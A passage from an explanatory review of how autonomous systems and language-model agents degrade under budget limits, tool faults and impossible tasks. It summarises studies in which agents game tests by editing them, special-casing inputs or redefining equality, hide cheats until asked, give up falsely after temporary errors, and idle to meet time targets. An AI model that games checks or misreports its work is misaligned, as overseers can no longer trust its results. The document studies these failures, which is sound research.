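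Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), two of whom helped design AERA, responded to the rise of language models in *The Holon System*. They argue that a trained network stops learning once it is deployed, so any large change in its task or surroundings means retraining it. They want machines that perform "work on command", such as a factory robot that can switch to a new product as soon as someone specifies it. Holon, their successor to AERA, is meant to balance the quality of its solutions against its deadlines and to include its own battery life and memory in its model of the world. The paper reports no tests of it.

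LocoFormer, a network that controls walking robots, adapted to the loss of a robot's lower legs without retraining, which contradicts their assumption that a network with fixed connections cannot adapt. That was a harder test of unforeseen change than any S1 faced, although LocoFormer, unlike AERA, cannot choose between goals.

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) accepts that large trained models dominate, but says they need too much data and energy and "always will" struggle with novelty, because novel situations by definition have few examples. He expects future systems to combine several approaches, and thinks designs such as AERA and NARS could do well as autonomous agents.

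The claim about novelty now looks too strong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisers of a series of abstract reasoning tests, concluded that AI reasoning was still tied to the knowledge in a model's training data. But on one of these tests, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Bennett's points about data and energy are more relevant to graceful degradation, because a machine that is short of power may be unable to run a large model, and one with a new fault may have very few examples to learn from.

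Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that keeps performing well under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect. This supports Nivel and colleagues' view, reflected in AERA's design, that such models matter. The proof applies however an agent is built, so a neural network that copes with enough different changes must also have learned such a model, even if it is harder to read than AERA's.

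### A layer that reasons about failure

A machine may be able to recover from unexpected trouble without writing most of its own code. In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* (2011), Cox and Perlis made much the same complaint about brittle systems, but proposed the less radical remedy of leaving the existing system as it was and adding a second program to watch it.

The metacognitive loop is a program that works in three steps. It detects when the system's behaviour or sensor readings differ from those expected, assesses what kind of failure might be responsible, and guides the system towards a response. It has general lists of signs of trouble, kinds of failure and possible remedies, one for each step. Probabilities connect the lists, so the program can estimate how likely each remedy is to work and choose the one with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks.

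Suppose a robot is moving much more slowly than it should, and fixing the problem is worth 10 points. Recalibrating a sensor has a 30% chance of working and a 1-point penalty, for an expected gain of 2 points. Switching to a spare motor has a 60% chance and a 3-point penalty, for a gain of 3. Calling a person has a 95% chance but an 8-point penalty, for a gain of 1.5. The program would switch to the spare motor. If the robot needed to save its last spare motor, the penalty for using it would be higher, and the program might recalibrate the sensor first.

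This resembles Livingstone, the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1, but Livingstone used detailed models of that spacecraft's parts. Cox and Perlis wanted categories general enough to apply to many machines, so that even an unforeseen problem would usually fit one. They report that the approach worked in many settings. Such a layer might have helped Waymo's cars, for example by detecting that replies from remote assistants were taking far longer than usual and trying something other than waiting.

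The loop's weakness is that people still write the lists. It can detect a problem without identifying it, which is an advantage over most fault protection, but it can only choose remedies that people have given it or that the existing system can learn. Cox and Perlis were starting to address this by having the program decide when the system should train for a new skill. Their approach is much easier to adopt than AERA because engineers can keep machines that already work well in normal conditions.

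### Research in 2025 and 2026

Both lines of research continue on a small scale. Cox and Perlis later planned a larger design, called MIDCA, that would apply the same three steps to ordinary thinking as well as to thinking about failure. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a survey of programs that monitor their own reasoning, includes both MIDCA and NARS.

Wang's approach has been the more active recently. Temple University (2025) announced a half-day workshop on NARS research at a conference on general AI in Reykjavik that August. *DriftScript* (2026) introduced a programming language for agents based on NARS, and *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presented a test for software that translates ordinary language into statements NARS can reason about. The test includes only translated examples that ONA ran and answered correctly. Such work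 could eventually combine the fluency of language models with a reasoner designed for shortages, but these projects mostly address programming and reasoning rather than what an agent should give up.

*Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty* (Eberding and Thórisson, 2023) describes how Thórisson's group extended AERA to handle noisy sensors and imprecise motors. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) added a way to form new causal models by analogy with familiar situations. AERA therefore no longer has to wait for something unexpected to happen before it forms a new model, which was one of the gaps that Nivel and colleagues had acknowledged. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024), a paper on planning and on programs that explain themselves, won a best paper award from the AGI Society.

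The program is now called the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture and is still being developed in Reykjavik. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* repeats the 2013 criticism of today's AI methods, adds lifelong learning as a fifth ability they lack, and says that AERA's agents "excel at handling novelty". Although the measures for overload have existed since 2013, nobody appears to have published a trial in which an agent loses processors or memory partway through a task.

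## Language-model agents working within a fixed budget

AERA's measures for overload remain untested, but researchers have run language-model agents until their budgets ran out. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps by calling software tools. Its makers do not plan each task in advance, so it has to decide as it works what to try, what to skip and when to stop. In 2026 trials, some agents used their whole budget without delivering anything, while others stopped with most of their budget unused and their work unfinished.

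### Tokens, tool calls, money and time

An agent works in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far and writes reasoning and a command for a tool, such as a search engine. The program that runs the agent carries out the command and adds the result to the record. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one.

Because the model rereads the whole record at every step, costs grow faster than the record does. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 420,000 tokens, although the finished record has only 40,000. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently read. If they charge a tenth of the normal price for reread tokens, the total cost falls to that of 78,000 tokens at full price.

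Tools can cost money too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, calculate the cost of a task as

total cost = cost of tokens + Σ (calls to each tool × its price per call).

The two parts tend to rise together because the model has to read whatever each tool returns. Agents also use time, and some use other resources, such as hours on a specialised processor.

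The agent's owner can set a limit on any of these. If the limit is a hard cut-off, the program running the agent stops it there, whatever it is doing, and only saved work counts. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that an agent nearing its limit should instead simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more. Foster also wants controls that act earlier, because an agent may have spent a lot of money or done something irreversible by the time it reaches the limit.

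### Answers that are usable at any time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) gave computer scientists a standard for degrading gracefully when time is short. It coined the term "anytime algorithms" for programs that return some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with more time. One of its examples is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The longer the robot studies an object, the more likely it is to classify it correctly, but it sometimes has very little time before the object reaches the end of the belt.

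They contrast this with "one-shot improvement", in which a program has nothing to offer until it finishes. If it needs time τ to produce an answer worth c, the value of stopping it after time t is

value(t) = 0 if t < τ, and c if t ≥ τ.

Suppose two agents each have 100 units of budget to write a report. The first spends 40 units on a short but complete draft worth 60 points, saves it, and then improves it by half a point per unit. The second works directly on a full version that would be worth 100 points but takes 110 units to finish.

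| Units spent when stopped | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 75 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 110 | 95 | 100 |

At the cut-off, the first agent has a good report and the second has nothing. If the second agent had needed only 90 units, it would have scored 100 points to the first agent's 90. Its average score is therefore higher only if it has more than a 90% chance of finishing in time. Dean and Boddy similarly accept that one-shot programs can do well when the available time varies little.

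An agent with several jobs also has to divide its budget among them. When extra thinking brings diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy have the program work on whichever answer is currently improving fastest. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems built from several anytime algorithms, for problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worthwhile.

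### Estimating what a task still needs

An agent that could predict how much budget a task would take would know when it was safe to aim for the full version. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether agents can make this prediction. They recorded each agent doing a task, then replayed the record to the same model one turn at a time and asked how much more budget it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. Replaying the record kept the budget used for estimating separate from the budget used for the task.

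For successful runs, a range scored zero if it did not contain the true figure. Otherwise, narrower ranges scored higher. If a run needed another 1,000 tokens, for example, a range of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6 out of 1, and a range of 500 to 900 would score zero.

There were four kinds of task:

- In Sokoban, a puzzle, the agent pushed boxes onto targets on a small grid, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
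- In Search-R1, it answered questions that took several steps of searching, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- In SWE-bench, it fixed reported problems in real software, with a limit of 160 turns.
- In Warehouse, it managed 24 weeks of simulated stock within limits on money, time and storage space.

The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Their ranges usually missed the true figure. The best result was Gemini's on Warehouse, where half of its ranges contained the true figure, while none of Qwen3's did on Search-R1. The models also had trouble judging whether a run would succeed. On a score that gives equal weight to recognising successes and failures, results ranged from 13% for Qwen3 on Sokoban to 67% for Gemini on Warehouse.

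Models that were better at a task were not much better at predicting the resources it would need. On Search-R1, Opus 4.7 answered 76% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 4.6 answered 71%, but Sonnet's estimated ranges contained the true figure 37% of the time, compared with 23% for Opus. Across the study, the correlation between success and the quality of the estimates was only about 0.35.

On every task, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save. An agent with this bias will often put off saving a draft because it expects to finish.

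### Stopping hopeless runs

Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model labeled it impossible could have saved money, even though these warnings came late.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | "Impossible" estimates during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
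| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The last column counts individual estimates, and one wrong estimate is enough to end a run that would have succeeded. If Gemini's mistakes were independent, such a run would have a 25% chance of being abandoned over ten estimates. But stopping early lowered the models' overall success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so the mistakes probably clustered in a few runs.

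Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of each success. Suppose 100 runs use 1,000 tokens each and 60 succeed, for an average of 1,667 tokens per success. If stopping early halves the tokens used by the 40 failed runs but loses three successes, the total falls to 80,000 tokens for 57 successes, or about 1,404 each. That is 16% fewer tokens per success, before counting those needed to ask for an estimate at every turn. This would suit someone with thousands of small tasks but not someone with a single important one.

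Stopping early is only part of graceful degradation because it saves resources for other tasks but produces nothing for the abandoned task. An agent that expects to fail could save a partial answer, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Training did help. On Sokoban, the small model Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of whether a run would succeed were correct only 25.5% of the time at first, but about 90% of the time after it trained on worked examples. Its ranges improved less, containing the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both worked examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely, because the model either called every task impossible or exploited the scoring with answers in an invalid format.

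Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, learned to judge success on Sokoban fairly well, but none of their ranges contained the true figure. The models also kept only 17–36% of their scores on a task they had not trained on. This training may therefore do little to help an agent on unfamiliar tasks, where it most needs good estimates.

### Agents stopped at five million tokens

*BAGEN* examined estimates made from recordings. In *Agent in a Bottle* (October 2026), Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues imposed a real cut-off. They gave each agent millions of similar items to process, far too many to put to a language model one at a time. The agent had to find a more efficient method, such as writing a program or training a small model, and save its answers in a file.

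Each run had a limit of ten hours and five million tokens, with text the model wrote counting double and re-read text counting one tenth. The agent could check its remaining time and tokens at any point, and its instructions stated that the run would end at either limit. The researchers replaced missing answers with uninformative ones, such as random labels.

Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, for a total of 60 runs. The tasks were extracting details from product listings, judging how relevant products were to shoppers' searches, and detecting text written by AI.

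The token limit stopped 21 of the runs, and eight of those had no answer file. Four of the eight were by GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Flash had one each. These agents ended up like the second agent in the example above. They could have avoided this by first writing a program with a few crude rules, which would have given them a complete file early on to replace as their methods improved.

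In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget. It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget soon ran out. Checking the budget between steps does not help much if a single step can use most of it. A spending limit inside the script would have been safer.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 stopped runs, telling the agents about the same budget but not enforcing it. Some average scores rose a lot. The last column compares the new score with the same model's score when it answered a sample of 1,000 items one at a time.

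| Model and task | Score with the cut-off | Score without it | Share of the one-at-a-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI text | 0.71 | 0.93 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI text | 0.50 | 0.80 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, product details | 0.18 | 0.39 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevance to searches | 0.20 | 0.27 | 49% |

A score of 0.50 on detecting AI text is no better than guessing. Each average covers only two runs, so luck may explain part of the change, but the cut-off evidently seriously harmed some agents' performance.

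The cut-off was not the main reason for weak results across the study. It stopped only 21 of the 60 runs, but 48 scored clearly below what the same model achieved when working one item at a time. At least 27 of those 48 therefore ended because the agent declared its work complete. When the repeated runs replaced the stopped ones, 47 runs still scored clearly below that level, though this count understates the improvement because a run can double its score and still fall short.

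Those agents had made other mistakes. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that showed the first 49 lines, with a warning that there were more. The agent concluded that it had only 49 items, answered those, and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Sonnet 5 twice used a small ready-made model on the product listings without training it first, scoring 0.19 and 0.11, compared with 0.44 when it answered items itself.

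Sonthalia and colleagues also wrote a simple script with the same token budget. It used a cheap model, GLM 5.3 Flash, to label as many items as the budget allowed, then trained two small models on the labels. The better of the two beat 31 of the 60 agent runs. The script could not run out of tokens at the wrong moment because people had decided beforehand how to use them and the later stages needed none.

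When an agent chose a good method, it saved far more than careful budgeting could. On the product listings, Opus 5 kept 95% of the score it got when handling items one at a time, and it spent about $31. Running the model on every item would have cost an estimated $27,914.

### Leaving the budget unspent

Agents on longer projects often have the opposite problem. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, an Oracle study from November 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues asked agents to do the work of an engineer who builds a system for a particular customer. The agents had to train a small model to turn questions into database queries, using at most 12 hours of GPU time.

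In one case, an agent planned about ten hours of GPU work but used less than five hours of its budget. The software reserved three GPUs instead of the intended one and counted the time on all three, so the work itself took only about an hour and a half. The study does not name the model.

Four models (GLM 5.3 Flash, Grok 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol) made two main attempts each, and only two of the eight attempts met all the customer's targets. Finishing under budget is not a fault in itself, but the agents skipped comparisons of starting models and training methods that they had time to run in the spare hours.

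GLM 5.3 Flash made a different kind of budget error. The 12-hour limit covered training, but the software that controlled the GPU also applied it to the final tests. With 1,184 seconds left, the agent skipped a test that needed about 3,000. People share the blame because the written instructions didn't clearly give the final tests a separate budget. The agent's arithmetic was correct, and skipping the test would have been sensible if the limit had really applied to it.

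In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found more underspending (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer a research question and write a paper. Both agents could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use what remained, but they stopped with more than half the money unspent and hours left. The agents' own automated reviews had never recommended accepting the papers, and human experts rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, had similar problems when the researchers repeated one of the projects.

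A simple program could have shown these agents that they had money left, but finding something useful to spend it on was harder. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

### Working for a requested time

Newer models vary widely in how well they control their running time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks in October 2026 and asked them to work for set periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours.

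| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It usually ran past the shortest time requested for each task and stopped before the longest. When the researchers ran Fable and Astra in each other's software, most of the gap between them remained, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

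Astra's result is impressive, but it does not show that Astra used the time well. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up. Astra also finished more than 5% late in 34% of its runs. Most of these delays were small, but at a hard cut-off, an agent that is even slightly late can lose all its work if it has not saved a draft. The agents in this trial faced no cut-off at the requested time, and they might have left more margin if they had.

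### Telling agents what they have left

One remedy is to show the agent its remaining budget at every step, so that it doesn't have to check. Tengxiao Liu and colleagues tried this in November 2025 with agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web. After each tool call, a short message called the Budget Tracker listed how many calls the agent had used and how many remained.

Without the tracker, raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls of each type increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's searches only from 13.8 to 14.2 per question. The model stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

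The tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On one set, BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.7% to 10.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. With the tracker and a limit of ten calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8%, about the same as with a limit of 100 and no tracker, and cost 31% less per question.

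The models were old and the gains small, but the effect was consistent. Newer models also seem to depend on outside cues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed indications of time from the records of finished runs, the typical error in estimating how long the model had worked grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra.

Eight runs in *Agent in a Bottle* returned nothing, which suggests that a budget display cannot make an agent act on what it reads. Operators can add firmer rules at design time, such as requiring a complete rough answer before the agent has used 40% of its budget, or reserving the last tenth for saving its work. Such rules apply to unforeseen tasks because they set a deadline for an answer without specifying its content. The agent would still decide how to do the task and which parts to leave out.

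## Language-model agents when tools fail or the task cannot be done

An agent with plenty of budget left can still get stuck because a tool has stopped working or the task is impossible as written. In recent trials, some agents kept calling tools that would never work, some gave up after temporary errors, and some cheated to make an impossible task look finished.

### Six ways to respond

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train fare by checking three companies' websites, and one site doesn't respond. The agent has at least six options.

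| Response | Example | Graceful? |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Load the page again | Yes, if the fault may pass |
| Find another route | Look up the fare on a ticket agency's site | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Deliver part and say so | Give the cheaper of two fares and name the missing company | Yes |
| Stop and report | Explain that the comparison failed | Yes, if the agent has nothing more useful to offer |
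| Invent a result | Make up the third fare | No |
| Break a rule to appear successful | Mark the third site as checked to satisfy an automatic test | No |

The last two can look better than an honest partial result to someone who sees only the final answer, which is why disclosure matters. If the agent says it checked only two of the three sites, it has degraded gracefully, and the user can check the third in a minute. Without that disclosure, the same answer is misleading, and the user may buy a more expensive ticket.

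The best response also depends on how long the fault will last. Suppose each tool call has a 20% chance of failing temporarily, and a task needs ten successful calls. An agent that never retries finishes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its tasks. One that tries each call up to three times finishes (1 − 0.2³)¹⁰, or 92%. If the tool is permanently broken, retrying only uses up the budget.

### Tools that stay broken

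In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues used a program that sat between agents and their tools and could corrupt, delay or block the tools' replies. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects.

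| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message | 71% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about a third of its words replaced | 14% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, however long it waits | 8% |
| Invalid output | A reply of the wrong data type | 4% |
| Delay | The right reply, 30 seconds late | 2% |
| Minor mistake | A reply with a few characters changed | 1% |

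About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. Online discussions probably over-represent permanent faults because people rarely report a glitch that disappears, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test.

Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks. Each model ran in three frameworks, or programs for running agents: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and a planner from a test suite called MCP-Bench. Another model scored the results from 0 to 10. Faults lowered the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23. Most agents still finished, but their answers were much worse.

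Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Of the runs with faults, it finished 91.1% and the smaller model finished 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher, at 3.68 against 3.26.

This is weaker evidence about model size than it seems. Both models come from one family, and the uncertainty is wide enough that either could have a modest advantage. More importantly, a permanent fault affected every later tool call in the run, whichever tool the agent tried. If every tool returns an error, even a more capable agent cannot get the data. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether larger models are better at working around a single broken tool.

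The frameworks led to different behaviour after a failed call.

| Framework | Tried a different tool | Retried the same tool | Stopped calling tools and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The planner writes a new list of tool calls each round, so it tends to move on to another tool. The other two frameworks end the run as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. LangChain's agents lost the least, but the evidence that the framework was the reason is only suggestive, partly because the planner made more calls and so encountered more faults.

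The planner's agents never distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one in the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined. They typically guessed that they had formatted the request wrongly, then changed a detail or switched to a similar tool; one agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### Honest answers that score zero

One agent in this trial told its user that it couldn't reach a map search tool and offered to try a different approach. It scored zero on every measure, as did an agent that said only that it couldn't run its tools. Another agent converted units from memory instead of calling the tool it was supposed to use. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, and its only low mark was for tool use.

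Iannillo and colleagues warn that common scoring methods give the same low mark to an agent that correctly reports a broken tool and does its best, and to an agent that fails to use its tools at all. The average of 3.23 therefore includes some graceful behaviour as well as real failure.

The problem gets worse if developers train agents on such scores. Suppose an invented answer goes undetected 30% of the time and then scores 8 points. Inventing an answer averages 2.4 points, while honestly reporting that the tool is down scores zero. Training would then favour invention unless the scorer gave honest reports more than 2.4 points or detected more of the inventions.

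### Giving up over a passing error

Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In *ComplexMCP* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues gave agents 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a flight-booking service. The agents had more than 300 tools, many of which worked only after another tool had set up what they needed, and some calls failed unpredictably. An agent succeeded only if it made every required change and no others.

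The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 94% for three human volunteers using the same tools. GPT-5.1 succeeded only 19% of the time, which Li and colleagues attribute largely to "strategic defeatism". After a temporary error, the agent would declare the task impossible and politely explain why, without retrying or looking for another tool. GPT-5.1 made fewer than three successful tool calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and the volunteers made about ten. Li and colleagues call the model GPT-5 when they discuss its defeatism, but their results list only GPT-5.1.

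Such a report discloses the failure but gets the cause wrong. Telling a user that a service is unavailable is useful only if the agent has made a reasonable effort to check. Stopping early did help GPT-5.1 make fewer unwanted changes than any other model. More persistent agents often assumed they were starting from a clean state. For example, an agent might check out a shopping cart without noticing that it already contained something the user hadn't asked for.

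All of these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may recover better. In both studies, the agents misjudged whether faults were temporary. Iannillo's agents treated permanent faults as temporary, while Li's did the reverse. Both groups would have done better with a simple routine of waiting and retrying a few times, trying a different tool, then stopping and reporting what happened.

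### When an error limit ends the run

Operators often limit the number of errors an agent may make so that it can't retry forever. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) shows how such a limit can end a compressed model's runs even when it recovers from errors as well as the original model does. The study compared language models with compressed versions that store each number in 4 bits instead of 16 and are cheaper to run. The agents handled simulated customer-service calls, and the test ended a run after ten failed tool calls.

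Compression had its largest effect on a model called Gemma-4-31B when it worked for a phone company.

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls per run | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Runs that succeeded despite at least one failed call | 55% | 55% |
| Runs ended by the error limit, out of 456 | 5 | 46 |
| Overall success | 66.7% | 65.4% |

The compressed model made more errors, but it was just as likely to recover from them. All 46 runs that hit the limit failed. Since overall success hardly changed, many of them would probably have failed anyway.

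Jang and colleagues calculated from the records of the same runs, without rerunning the agents, that a stricter limit of two errors would widen the gap between the versions from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. This was the only one of the ten combinations of model and type of call in which a stricter limit opened a large gap.

Nearly all the failed calls were to real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for a phone's airplane mode. After each failed call, Jang and colleagues reminded the agent which tools it had and asked it to correct the mistake. Failed calls by the compressed model fell to 0.21 per run, no run reached the error limit, and success rose to 71.3%. An error limit counts ten different, correctable mistakes the same as ten repeats of a call that cannot succeed, so it works better as a last resort than as the main safeguard.

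### Coding tests that no honest program can pass

Unlike the tasks described so far, those in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) are impossible even when the tools work. The benchmark consists of programming problems from two standard collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with tests altered to contradict the written instructions. Some tasks have a changed expected answer in one test, and others have an added test that contradicts an existing one.

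For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass that test only by cheating, perhaps by adding an exception for 7, so the share of impossible tasks it passes is its cheating rate. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

On SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Rates were much lower on the simpler LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of tasks with one altered test. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others made an exception for the tested case, counted the test's calls to the program so that they could change the answer, or redefined "equals" so that any comparison returned true.

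Some agents also explained the cheating away. When one test required a program to prefer an outdated setting that the task was meant to replace, Claude Opus 4.1 changed the program to pass the test and called the change "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. A second model checking for cheats accepted the explanation. Such checkers caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but 42–65% on SWE-bench.

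The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one. The strict instruction told the model to stop, explain any faulty test and not shape its code to pass. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instruction. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where looser wording raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

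Giving agents an explicit way to give up helped where changing the wording of their instructions alone did not. In the standard set-up, an agent that failed the tests got feedback and had to keep submitting. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

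### Newer models and the effect of one sentence

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench part of this experiment in November 2026 with different software and newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 3%, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2%. The models always cheated by making an exception for the faulty test. No model passed a task with contradictory tests, which a single exception cannot satisfy.

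Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and ran it again on 60 tasks that each had one altered test.

| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not make exceptions for particular tests | 1 |

None of these sentences measurably reduced Sonnet's success on normal tasks. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each run, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats in the main study. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 before being asked. Asking for a report is therefore a simple safeguard, at least with these models, but it works only if someone reads the report.

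A badly chosen sentence can increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told some agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 who saw that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who did not see it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, a warning to avoid methods that would not generalise did not reliably reduce cheating. The warning may have been too vague, since the most effective sentence in Ghosh's trial named the exact behaviour to avoid.

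Researchers disagree about whether agents cheat because they have failed repeatedly. In Ghosh's records, half the cheats came by the fourth step, and 16 of the 55 came before the agent had run any tests. A string of failed tests did not predict cheating. But *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) identifies an internal signal in three open-weight models that rises as a task goes badly and tends to rise in the steps before a cheat. Weakening the signal moderately reduced cheating in one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B. Weakening it further led the model to read failed tests as passes.

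Both findings could be right, because the models differed and Ghosh's agents could see the faulty test as soon as they opened the file. If an agent cheats as soon as it sees a faulty test, a safeguard that triggers only after several failures would come too late. It is safer to make the option of giving up available from the start.

Cheating also makes agents harder to measure. R&D World reported that METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, tried to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher cheating rate than in any public model. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised METR's estimate of task length about tenfold, to more than 270 hours of human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding those attempts removed some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of its figures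 a robust measurement.

One remedy is to record an agent's honesty separately from its success. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a similar experiment that uses contradictory tests and records whether the agent cheated, whether its report mentioned the contradiction, and whether it claimed that every test had passed. A scorer could then reward an agent that failed the tests and explained why.

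### Fixed safeguards or improvisation

Engineers can try to make agents more resilient by adding fixed safeguards around them, many of which ordinary software already uses. A time limit stops a program from waiting forever for a reply. A circuit breaker stops it from calling a service that has failed several times in a row, then allows an occasional call to check whether it has recovered. A declared fallback states in advance what the program will do if it can't use the service.

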